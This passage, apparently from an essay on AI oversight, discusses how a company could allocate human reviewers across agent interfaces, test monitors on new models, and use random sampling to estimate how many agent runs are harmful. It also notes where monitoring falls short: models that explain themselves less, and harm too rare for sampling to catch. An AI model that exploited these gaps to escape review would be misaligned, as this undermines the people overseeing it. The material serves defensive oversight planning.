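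Before deploying a new model, the company could give it equivalent tasks in every interface, including simulated harmful ones. It could decide in advance to move some reviewers to screen agents if the model's success rate on hour-long harmful tasks through a screen comes within, say, ten percentage points of its rate through a terminal. It should test the monitors at the same time, because a new model that explains itself less may be harder to monitor even if it is no more capable. The company should also reconsider how it divides its reviewers when an agent's permissions change. A screen agent that gains access to the payroll can immediately do more harm, regardless of its benchmark scores.

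The calculation needs an accurate estimate of how many runs are harmful, and a company that counts only the runs its monitors flag will underestimate that number. Reviewing a random sample of runs from every interface helps correct this. If a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 random runs, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. In the example, reviewing 300 runs from each interface would take 4,200 units, mostly for robots, which is 3% of what reviewing everything would take.

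Random review is useful for noticing common problems that nobody told the monitor to look for, especially in interfaces where the company does little other monitoring, but it can't measure very rare harm. If one terminal run in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.
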